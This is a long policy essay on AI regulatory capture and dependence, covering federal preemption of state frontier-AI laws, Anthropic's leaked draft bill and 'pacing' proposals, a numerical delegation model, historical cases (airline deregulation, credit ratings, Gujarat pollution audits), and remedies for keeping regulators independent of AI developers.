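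Developers could avoid all three state laws if Congress overrode them, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A House bill in June 2026 combined audits of frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would also require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI.

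The usual argument for overriding state AI laws is that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. This is a good argument for a small firm that sells recruitment software across the country, but it is much weaker for the frontier laws, since only three states have them, their main duties are similar, and small firms are exempt from most of them. Almost all the savings from overriding those three laws would go to the largest developers.

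An override might still leave the public safer if the federal rules were stronger. National audits would be more useful than audits that depend on one state's law, and Illinois's do not start until 2028. But the federal duties would need to be ready when the state duties end. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework for federal rules that OpenAI published in June specified the override of state law far more fully than how to measure a model's risks, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments. If Congress passed such a plan unchanged, the state laws could disappear years before anyone had built the institutions meant to replace them.

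### The request to slow down together

Unusually, some developers responded to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 by calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, and employees of AI labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also proposed a US-led international forum to certify companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

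*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

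Antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to develop models more slowly. American courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal regardless of its benefits, and a joint slowdown might count as one. For joint safety research, they would normally weigh the benefits against the harms. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The administration's criticism uses business slang, in which a moat is whatever protects a company from competition.

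Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) also calls the request for an antitrust suspension a ruse, but it proposes a way to structure safety talks.

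Developers could profit from a joint slowdown even if it made nobody safer. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to take customers from the other. If both wait a year, each keeps its customers and delays the expense. A third developer that is a year behind also benefits if it is free to catch up, but it stays a year behind if the agreement holds it to the same speed. Whether a slowdown protects the leading developers from competition therefore depends largely on which developers it covers.

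But Sacks's advice to slow down without an exemption doesn't remove the problem. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and if it agrees with the others to slow down, it risks prosecution. Lawfare notes that Anthropic had already said it expected to slow or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. A narrower solution would be for Congress to protect specified kinds of safety cooperation, as it already does for sharing information about cyberattacks, or for the antitrust agencies to issue guidance on good-faith safety research, as Lawfare suggests. Neither would need to cover agreements on prices or customers. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, so the idea had support in Congress before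 Amodei's essay appeared.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. If the government makes all developers adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, only its competitors face extra costs. Anthropic would gain the same advantage if a regulator with no ties to the company looked for the best existing practice and required it, so the advantage alone cannot show whether the company influenced the rule.

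*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. The speed limits would probably restrict the leading developers first, because their models are closest to being able to build successors. The limits might also stop a follower from catching up quickly.

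### Anthropic's leaked bill

Between the two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. A leaked draft is useful evidence of what a company asks for when it does not expect the public to read the request. This draft was narrower than Amodei's June proposal.

| | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
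| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and whom the labs may pay |
| Who can block a model | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| What justifies blocking | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds these up | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control |

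*What Anthropic's chief executive proposed in public and what the company circulated in private.*

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft bill, a lab's payment to an evaluator could not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how these provisions would work together. Evaluators could certify themselves, which would give them a reason to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to the court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the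 public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A judge would still hear about that harm, because the department has to prove it, but the draft explicitly requires the court to consider only the harm of blocking the model.

The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported. It would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any later tightening would need a new act of Congress. Hashim judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which requires evaluators to be licensed. He also credits it with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

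Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that members of Congress had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that some would not support one that put no limit on regulation. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the draft kept protections for children, whistleblower laws and liability under state common law, and did not replace the government's export controls or national security powers. He thought the power to halt a model needed a guard against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody could ever use that power.

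Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse. In February the administration had ordered agencies to stop using its products, an order that a judge later found to be unlawful retaliation, and in June it had forced two of the company's models off the market for a time. Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks the draft deals with it in the wrong sequence. Because some AI accidents cannot be undone, he would let the government stop a model first and have a court review the order quickly afterwards. That would protect a developer from a baseless order without leaving a dangerous model in use during the court case. His proposal suggests that Anthropic could have guarded against political abuse with less risk to safety.

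Congress has not passed the draft, so it is not an example of capture. If Congress passed it unchanged, there would be a fair case for corrosive capture, and the company's authorship would be unusually direct evidence of influence. The leak made that outcome less likely. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to leave states a larger role, including over standards for evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promised changes.

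### Judging an accusation of capture

Opponents of a rule can try to defeat it by alleging capture, whether or not the allegation is true. A large developer may benefit from a law, but an investor in small AI companies saves money if the allegation stops a law that would bind those companies. Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker, who made similar criticisms of Anthropic in August, both come from venture capital. They and Amodei all have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check both the allegation and Amodei's denial.

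A fair check starts with a particular clause, because claims about a company's "strategy" can't be tested. The next step is to work out what the clause costs each kind of company and what the public gets in return. The most revealing step is to remove the alleged advantage from the clause and see who still supports it. For example, critics who say that mandatory testing would crush startups should be willing to accept testing that exempts startups or that the government pays for. If people defend a rule as purely about safety, they should be willing to accept a version that gives their own company no head start.

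Sacks's position does not do especially well on this test. He objects to any AI agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, so exempting small companies would not satisfy him. His other reasons, chiefly that queues for approval would put the United States behind China, are arguments against regulation in general. The product liability he prefers could also favour incumbents. A $500 million judgment would bankrupt most startups, while the largest developers could pay it out of a few days' or weeks' revenue.

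Anthropic passes this test when it supports state laws that bind it and exempt its smaller rivals. Its draft bill does worse, because it would have removed those same laws, a change from which Anthropic would have gained most, and replaced them with rules that were weaker in important respects. The equivalent test for OpenAI is whether it would accept an override of state law that took effect only once the federal assessors were at work. Meta and the backers of Leading the Future say they want one national standard instead of many state ones. They could show they mean it by supporting a national standard at least as strict as California's.

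## How dependence could build up and become hard to reverse

A rule that favours the largest developers does limited harm if the next legislature can replace it, but the harm could last much longer if the government has by then lost the people who could write a better one. That loss could happen through a ratchet, a process in which each step is easier to take than to reverse, so steps accumulate in one direction.

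Dependence ratchets up only if one step makes the next more likely and is harder to reverse than to take. Closing an agency's testing laboratory may meet both conditions, because the agency will need outside help with the next model, and assembling a new team will take far longer than dismissing the old one did. Hiring a translator for a year meets neither condition.

### From delegation to lost skill

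Dependence could start when an agency with too few testers lets developers run routine safety tests on their own models. Its testers have less to do, so some leave and the agency doesn't replace them. Those who stay read test reports but no longer run tests, and they get worse at spotting a weak test. When a new kind of model arrives, they trust the developer's judgement on that as well. Eventually the agency writes developers' methods into its rules, because nobody there knows another way to test models.

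*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a future with much more capable AI. In its scenario, officials come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more. They gradually lose their skills until they can no longer contest the AI systems' decisions.

The link between delegation and lost skill is uncertain. Nobody has measured it among the FDA reviewers who use AI tools, and delegation could even improve officials' skills if they spend the time it saves on harder problems. But skills can also decline before anyone delegates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a finance ministry expects AI to be testing models within three years, it has little reason to pay for a five-year training programme for human testers, and the resulting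 shortage then makes the AI necessary.

A method written into the rules can be slow to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how procedural requirements discourage American agencies from updating their rules, and warns that early rules can lock in early designs and entrench incumbents. For example, a rule might require a test that works only on chatbots, because the largest developers sell chatbots. A newcomer with a different kind of system would then have to wait for an amendment. Dickinson prefers general law, such as liability for harm, which prescribes no test that could go out of date. But courts would still need experts to explain what went wrong, and many of those experts work for developers.

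### An illustration with numbers

In Dessein's model of delegation, a regulator gains by letting the firm decide whenever the firm's bias toward lax rules, b, is smaller than the typical error (root mean squared error) of the regulator's own judgement. This example also assumes that the work costs the firm money, so the firm will take the job only if b can be at least 0.1, an invented figure.

At first the regulator's error is 0.08, so it keeps control. Then staff cuts, or models that change faster than officials can study them, raise the error to 0.12. The firm would now write better rules, so the regulator delegates to it. The regulator's staff then get no practice, and after some years their error reaches 0.2. The firm can now push its lean to 0.19 and keep the role, because officials would still do slightly worse on their own.

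| Stage | Regulator's typical error | Firm's lean (b) | Who decides | Mean squared error of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.08 | 0.10 | Regulator | 0.0064 |
| After staff cuts or faster AI progress | 0.12 | 0.10 | Firm | 0.0100 |
| After skills fade | 0.20 | 0.19 | Firm | 0.0361 |

*An illustration of how a regulator could lose control through decisions that each make sense.*

The regulator made the best choice available to it at every stage, but the mean squared error still ended up more than five times as large as at the start, and every rule now errs in the firm's favour. The firm may have had nothing to do with the staff cuts. Dependence turns into capture when the firm uses the regulator's weakness to push the rules further in its favour.

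After its old budget is restored, a regulator needs time to bring its error back down to the old level. Suppose the regulator takes the job back and its error falls with practice by 0.03 a year, from 0.2 in the first year to 0.08 in the fifth. If the firm would have kept leaning by 0.19, the regulator's rules are slightly worse than the firm's would have been in the first year, but the improvement in the second year more than makes up for it.

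The firm can make this choice much harder by offering to lean by only 0.1 again. The regulator's rules would then be worse than the firm's for four years, and it would take about 17 more years of better rules to make up the loss. A government with an election in three years would probably leave the firm in charge. Once the threat had passed, the firm could go back to 0.19.

These results assume that officials improve only by doing the work. If they could practise while the firm kept the job, their error would fall without a period of worse rules, and the firm would have to bias the rules less and less in its own favour to keep the job.

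### Slow and fast progress

Slow AI progress gives a regulator more occasions to delegate, but also more chances to correct a mistake. If progress is fast, officials who fall too far behind may hand over a whole field at once, which leaves fewer occasions to delegate and fewer chances to correct a mistake.

Suppose a government reviews its regulator's budget every year, and each review has a 20% chance of leading it to rebuild the regulator's skills. If dependence takes eight years to build up, there is a 17% chance that the government doesn't act in time. If it takes two years, the chance is 64%. However, gradual change is easier to miss. If that lowered the chance of action at each review to 5%, the chance of the government not acting in eight years would rise to 66%, and a slow build-up would be no safer than a fast one.

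Fast progress also pushes governments to use whatever powers they already have. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, say the United States is accumulating "regulatory debt" by using laws written for other purposes. They compare this to shortcuts in software, which make each later addition harder. One of their examples is the use of export controls against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. That measure was easy to reverse, but a government that relies on such measures doesn't build the expertise it will need for the next model.

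### "Gradual Disempowerment" and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues describe a much larger process that would also be hard to reverse, in which humanity could lose influence to AI systems without any AI trying to seize power. They argue that governments serve people partly because governments need them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to apply its laws, and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI did this work, a government could ignore its citizens more easily, even if it still held elections. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and so can act more independently of their citizens.

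Parts of this argument apply to regulators. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Oversight boards may stay in place but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy, and reviewing an AI's decision may require another AI. Companies can also use economic power to gain political influence, and use that influence to gain more economic power. For example, a developer that profits from a weak rule has more money to spend on keeping it weak.

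In the full scenario of *Gradual Disempowerment*, even the people who run or own companies eventually lose their influence. Regulatory capture, in which those people gain influence over officials, does not have to go nearly that far.

The critics doubt this last stage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that executives, officials and owners of capital would keep their power if AI systems did what they were told, so power would more likely end up with a few people. That outcome is closer to regulatory capture than the one in the original thesis. The paper also argues that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI shared people's aims, much as delegating to a firm with a small bias can be in Dessein's model.

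It also argues that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. This is a good reply to the claim that disaster is unavoidable, but it is less convincing for a regulator that is losing its own judgement. That regulator may not notice the problem, and the AI it uses for help may come from the company it oversees.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen sees no real argument that AIs would collude against humans, and he expects checks and balances to last. But Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario doesn't require AIs to coordinate. Companies that each follow their own interest could produce the same result.

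Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out political opposition and conflict, which could slow or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and think people can still intervene, but they mostly explain why resistance might fail. The same objection applies to the sequence from delegation to lost skill, which also includes nothing that could slow or reverse it.

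A claim that people have permanently lost influence needs especially strong evidence. Under the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic means of ever regaining that influence. Some regulators have favoured an industry for decades and then changed, so a long period of capture isn't enough to meet that standard.

### How American airlines lost their protection

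The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the American agency closest to a proven case of capture, protected established airlines for four decades. When federal control of routes and fares began in 1938, 16 airlines kept the main national routes they already flew. The board admitted no newcomers to that group up to 1976, although traffic was growing by about 15% a year, according to Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation*. Even an established airline had to show that it would not harm a rival before it could fly the rival's route. Continental Airlines spent eight years trying to get permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, then sued, according to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (2022).

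The Civil Aeronautics Board had no power over airlines that flew within a single state, and those airlines charged lower fares. In 1974, the 338-mile flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost $18.75 on Pacific Southwest Airlines. The 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67 on a regulated airline. Economists had been publishing such comparisons since 1965, but the board had not changed its policy.

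At hearings in 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy tested the possible explanations for the gap in fares, using evidence gathered by Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later became a Supreme Court justice. The two routes carried similar numbers of passengers, and federal data showed no extra cost from bad weather. The airlines' own trade association could explain only about $6 of the difference, which was $20 to $30 on most routes.

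The board itself then changed under Alfred Kahn, an economist who became its chairman in 1977. He reversed the burden of proof at underused airports, where airlines had to show why the board should keep competitors out. He also allowed fare cuts before fare rises, so that passengers would see the benefits early.

Congress began airline deregulation with air cargo, where opposition was weakest. Cargo airlines wanted to fly larger planes, and passenger airlines were concentrating on their own part of the bill. Congress deregulated cargo in November 1977, and the quick success of that change made the passenger law of October 1978 easier to pass. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated the airlines, closed at the end of 1984.

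The established airlines may also have had less to defend than it seemed. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013) notes that high fares had not brought the airlines unusually high profits. Because they could not compete on price, they added flights, and by the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. The large airlines and their unions still fought the reform, but the industry's opposition eventually splintered.

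Scholars disagree about what mattered most in bringing about airline deregulation. According to *What caused airline deregulation*, the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk credit the power of ideas, because the best-organised interests opposed the change. Levine, in *Revisionism Revised?*, suggests that bad regulation may come from mistakes that a democracy can correct. Bailey stresses the reformers' role, but she served on the board under Kahn and helped carry out the reform. Borenstein and Rose find no entirely satisfactory explanation for why the change came in 1978 rather than earlier or later.

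Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to admit new airlines as a warning about AI. The board's abolition shows that a government can undo long-standing capture, but it is weaker evidence that a government can recover from dependence. Congress freed the airlines by removing rules, which required no skill that the board had lost. Abolishing a safety agency that had become too weak to test AI models would only make things worse, and the government would have to build a better one.

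### Why credit ratings were harder to remove

Financial regulators' reliance on credit ratings is a closer comparison, because the regulators delegated a judgement. A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to help decide how much capital stockbrokers needed, and it gave official status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Dozens of laws and rules came to refer to officially recognised ratings, according to the Cato Institute. The three agencies also switched from charging investors to charging the borrowers they rated, which gave them a reason to give generous ratings.

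Highly misleading credit ratings contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules and find alternatives, which Mollengarden writes proved harder than it looked. Regulators had rewritten most of the rules by 2016, according to the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, but Bradshaw still found substantial reliance on ratings in 2020. In June 2023 the SEC replaced ratings in another rule with a standard based on credit risk models, a change Commissioner Lizarraga (2023) supported.

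Regulators also went back to ratings in an emergency. When the Federal Reserve set up loans for companies early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it required borrowers to have good ratings from "major" agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. An AI regulator in a crisis might similarly turn to the largest developers' tests because it had nothing else ready.

Investors' habits, as well as law, support the three agencies' position. The three issued 96% of ratings by the SEC's count, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). Pension funds and insurers routinely buy only bonds that S&P or Moody's has rated, according to Open Banker, so a smaller agency can have official recognition and still struggle to find customers. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* notes that the 2010 reform added registration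 and reporting duties that made entry more expensive, which may even have helped the incumbents.

The airline reformers could point to cheaper flights in California, but regulators who wanted to stop using credit ratings had to find another way to judge thousands of borrowers. They replaced the ratings in most of their rules, so their dependence was not permanent, but doing so took more than a decade.

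### What could interrupt the process in AI

Rivalry among developers makes a regulator less dependent on any one of them. A rival can point out that a company's test is too easy, and an agency can change suppliers, as the FDA did when it replaced Claude with Gemini. AI could weaken this protection if the leading developer uses its models to speed up its research so much that rivals fall behind. The regulator would then have only one company to ask about the most capable models. Rivalry also helps little when all developers want the same lax rule.

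Scandals can force a government to act even when officials have grown comfortable with an arrangement. Congress tightened the rules on delegating aircraft certification to manufacturers after the two 737 MAX crashes, and it moved to reduce regulators' reliance on credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. AI could help expose scandals, because a journalist with a good model can search 30,000 pages of test records in an afternoon, but the developer usually holds those records. Even an investigator who has them could miss the most damaging page if they use the developer's own model to search them.

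A change of government can bring in people with no ties to the old arrangement. Kahn brought academics and a congressional aide to the Civil Aeronautics Board, and they already understood airline markets. A new minister for AI could find similar people at universities and non-profits, though few of them would have worked with an unreleased model.

AI could weaken this force more than the others. If AI tools had replaced most of an agency's staff, the new minister would inherit a contract with a developer and few officials who could do the work without the developer's tools. The argument about tax revenue in *Gradual Disempowerment* points to a further obstacle. If a large share of a government's income came from AI companies' profits, any party in office would hesitate to restrain them.

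When several jurisdictions regulate the same industry, comparing their results can reveal one government's mistakes, as comparing the board's fares with California's did. The EU, Britain and the American states with their own AI laws could provide such comparisons now. One company would struggle to capture all of them, and a developer that passed a weak test in one place might fail a stricter one elsewhere. A federal law that overrode the states' rules would remove some of these comparisons. The rest could become less useful if every agency analysed its evidence with the same two or three AI models, because the same omission could then appear in every agency's analysis.

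Comparisons also depend on public information. Anyone could look up the fare from Boston to Washington, but people outside government can compare two agencies' tests of a model only if both agencies publish the results.

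## Ways to reduce dependence and what they cost

Each kind of dependence needs its own remedy. Publishing test results, for example, would let outsiders compare regulators, but it would not give a regulator the staff or tools to run its own tests. Most remedies also give companies something new to influence.

### Finding out what developers know

A legal power to compel documents is the most direct remedy when a developer withholds information. The EU has this power, and Britain's government is seeking it. It takes few resources to enact but many to use, because officials who ask for everything may get more pages than they can read. They would do better to ask for every run of one named test, including the failures, with a signed statement from an executive that nothing is missing.

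Officials also need to know which safety tests developers run. They could require developers to register each test in advance, as medical researchers register clinical trials. A registered test with no reported result would then be a warning sign. Developers could weaken this rule by getting "exploratory" tests exempted and then calling most of their tests exploratory.

Employees can reveal unregistered tests, but protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone who could lose shares worth millions. American law sometimes lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991), a paper on preventing capture, notes that England relied heavily on such suits in the 14th and 15th centuries. When the US Congress revived the idea, many cases followed, mostly against defence contractors suspected of defrauding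 the government.

A whistleblower's reward depends on the size of the fine. A 20% share of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $200,000, which is unlikely to persuade an engineer with $10 million in shares to come forward. The same share of a €900 million European fine would be €180 million, enough to attract many weak tips that officials would have to investigate. A developer could also weaken the remedy by persuading legislators to make employees complain to a company hotline first.

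Publicly funded research can give regulators knowledge that no developer controls. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety, and a call from leading researchers to devote a third of research funding to safety. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, equal to 14 years of the American testing centre's budget. With a run 1% as large, costing $1.4 million, researchers could plant a flaw in a model and see whether a standard safety test finds it, though the result might not hold for larger models. If the government rented the computers from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, the researchers would depend on companies that build frontier models or own stakes in their developers.

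### Hiring and keeping experts

Forty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, twice the American centre's whole budget, and many could still earn more at a developer. But the government may not need to match developers' pay. Ball observes that the British and American testing institutes have, by most accounts, hired able people who accepted the obstacles of government employment to serve the public. He also blames recruiting problems on slow hiring, which an agency could fix more cheaply than low pay.

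A cooling-off period bars officials from joining a regulated company for some time after they leave the agency. If a developer would pay an official $1 million a year more than her next-best job, a two-year ban costs her $2 million, so she may choose not to join the agency at all. The government could offset part of that loss by continuing to pay her during the ban. If ten people left each year and each received $200,000 a year for two years, this would cost $4 million a year.

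The mixed evidence on the revolving door doesn't support barring all agency staff from later working for developers, and a ban could discourage testers who work hard to impress a future employer. Restricting only the officials who decide whether a developer must fix a flaw makes more sense. An agency short of experts will still be tempted to grant exemptions, and the people it most wants to exempt may be those with the closest ties to developers.

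Disclosure is cheaper, and an agency that names its lead evaluators could also record their shareholdings and any talks about future jobs. Ball suggests further limits for private oversight bodies that an agency could also adopt, including making staff sell their shares, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the board, and capping the proportion of staff who have worked in the industry. In a unit of 36 people, a cap of one third would allow 12 people from industry. Once those places were filled, the agency might have to reject the only applicant who had trained a frontier model.

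Agencies can also rotate officials between companies so that no official gets too close to one company. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that rotation hinders useful cooperation as well as capture. They build on a model by the political scientist John Scholz in which a firm and an official deal with each other repeatedly. When both cooperate, the firm follows the purpose of the law and the official overlooks trivial breaches.

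Suppose each side scores 3 points when both cooperate, but if one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each side starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. A side that cheats once gains 2 points now but loses 3 at the next meeting, when the other retaliates. Cheating therefore leaves a side worse off if the next meeting counts for more than two thirds as much as this one.

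The weight each side gives the next meeting depends on its patience and on the chance that they will meet again. If a side values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's and the chance of meeting again is 90%, the weight is 0.86, and cooperation lasts. If rotating officials cuts that chance to 50%, the weight falls to 0.48, and cooperation breaks down. Rotation does less damage if each new official follows the same policy as the last, because the firm is still dealing with the same agency.

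### Choosing and checking AI tools

The simplest protection is to bar regulators from using a developer's model on matters that affect that developer. The US Transportation Department could keep using Gemini for aviation rules but use another company's model for rules on driverless cars, because Google's parent company owns Waymo. The department would have to pay for a second contract and train staff on both tools.

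A second model can also check the first one's drafts. Suppose each model misses an important omission 30% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they were trained on similar text and always miss the same things, both will still miss it 30% of the time, and the regulator will have paid for a second contract without catching any more omissions.

An agency has more control if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because the maker cannot see its questions, change the model or withdraw it. Eight chips running all year at $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000, plus the staff to maintain the system. But an open-weight model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, and its answers can still favour its maker, as those of DeepSeek's models did in Finke and Casper's experiment.

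Officials could test a model for omissions, the kind of slant that matters most in rulemaking. They could write 50 draft rules with a loophole that helps the model's maker and 50 with an equally obvious loophole that helps an unrelated company, then ask the model to find the loopholes. If it found 45 of the loopholes that helped the unrelated company but only 30 of those that helped its maker, the gap would be very unlikely to have arisen by chance. The agency would have to keep the drafts secret so that a developer couldn't train its model to pass, and repeat the test after every update.

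With each proposed rule, agencies could also publish a short record of the model and version used, the passages it drafted and the changes officials made. Outside experts could then concentrate on the passages most likely to have gaps. Keeping this record takes time, and officials in a hurry might leave out some of their use of AI. Publishing every prompt would be a mistake, because it would make the useful details harder to find and might reveal which company the agency was investigating.

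### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to make outside tests more honest comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The scheme already had standard safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors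 were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
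- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it.

| | Plant picks and pays the auditor | New system |
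|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

*Audit results in Gujarat. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.*

Some audit firms worked under both systems and gave more honest reports under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollution did not clearly change. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, says that plants cut "air and water pollutants by 28 percent", which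 makes the effect sound broader than it was.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because of how the regulator set penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

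The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They thought the changes depended on each other. Without repeat visits, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor for a good report.

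Gujarat then adopted the reform without the repeat visits. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, and the state's High Court, which had created the audit scheme, agreed in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by the experiment's funder, 3ie, found that officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of having experts repeat the measurements on site. 3ie suggests that the reason may be a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but continued to let plants certify themselves.

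Illinois could try three measures together when its AI audits begin in 2028. The state would assign auditors from an approved list, developers would pay into a fund, and a second team would repeat some tests. If audits of five developers cost $5 million each and the repeated tests added 20%, the total would be $30 million a year. A developer with $65 billion in revenue would pay less than 0.01% of its revenue.

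The AI version would be harder to run. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and standard ways to measure pollution, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Two good ones may disagree about what a model can do, so a repeat test would not always show who was wrong. Auditors might also be lenient with a developer that could hire them for other work, so the state would have to bar them from taking such work for some years.

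### Giving outsiders information and standing

Ayres and Braithwaite's main remedy, tripartism, adds a public-interest group to the dealings between the regulator and the company. The group gets the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take the company to court. An official who agrees to a weak safety test then knows that the group can see the agreement and challenge it.

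The group doesn't have to attend every meeting to have this effect. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations could send people to only about 50 standards committees at a time. It turned down some other invitations "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it could still step in.

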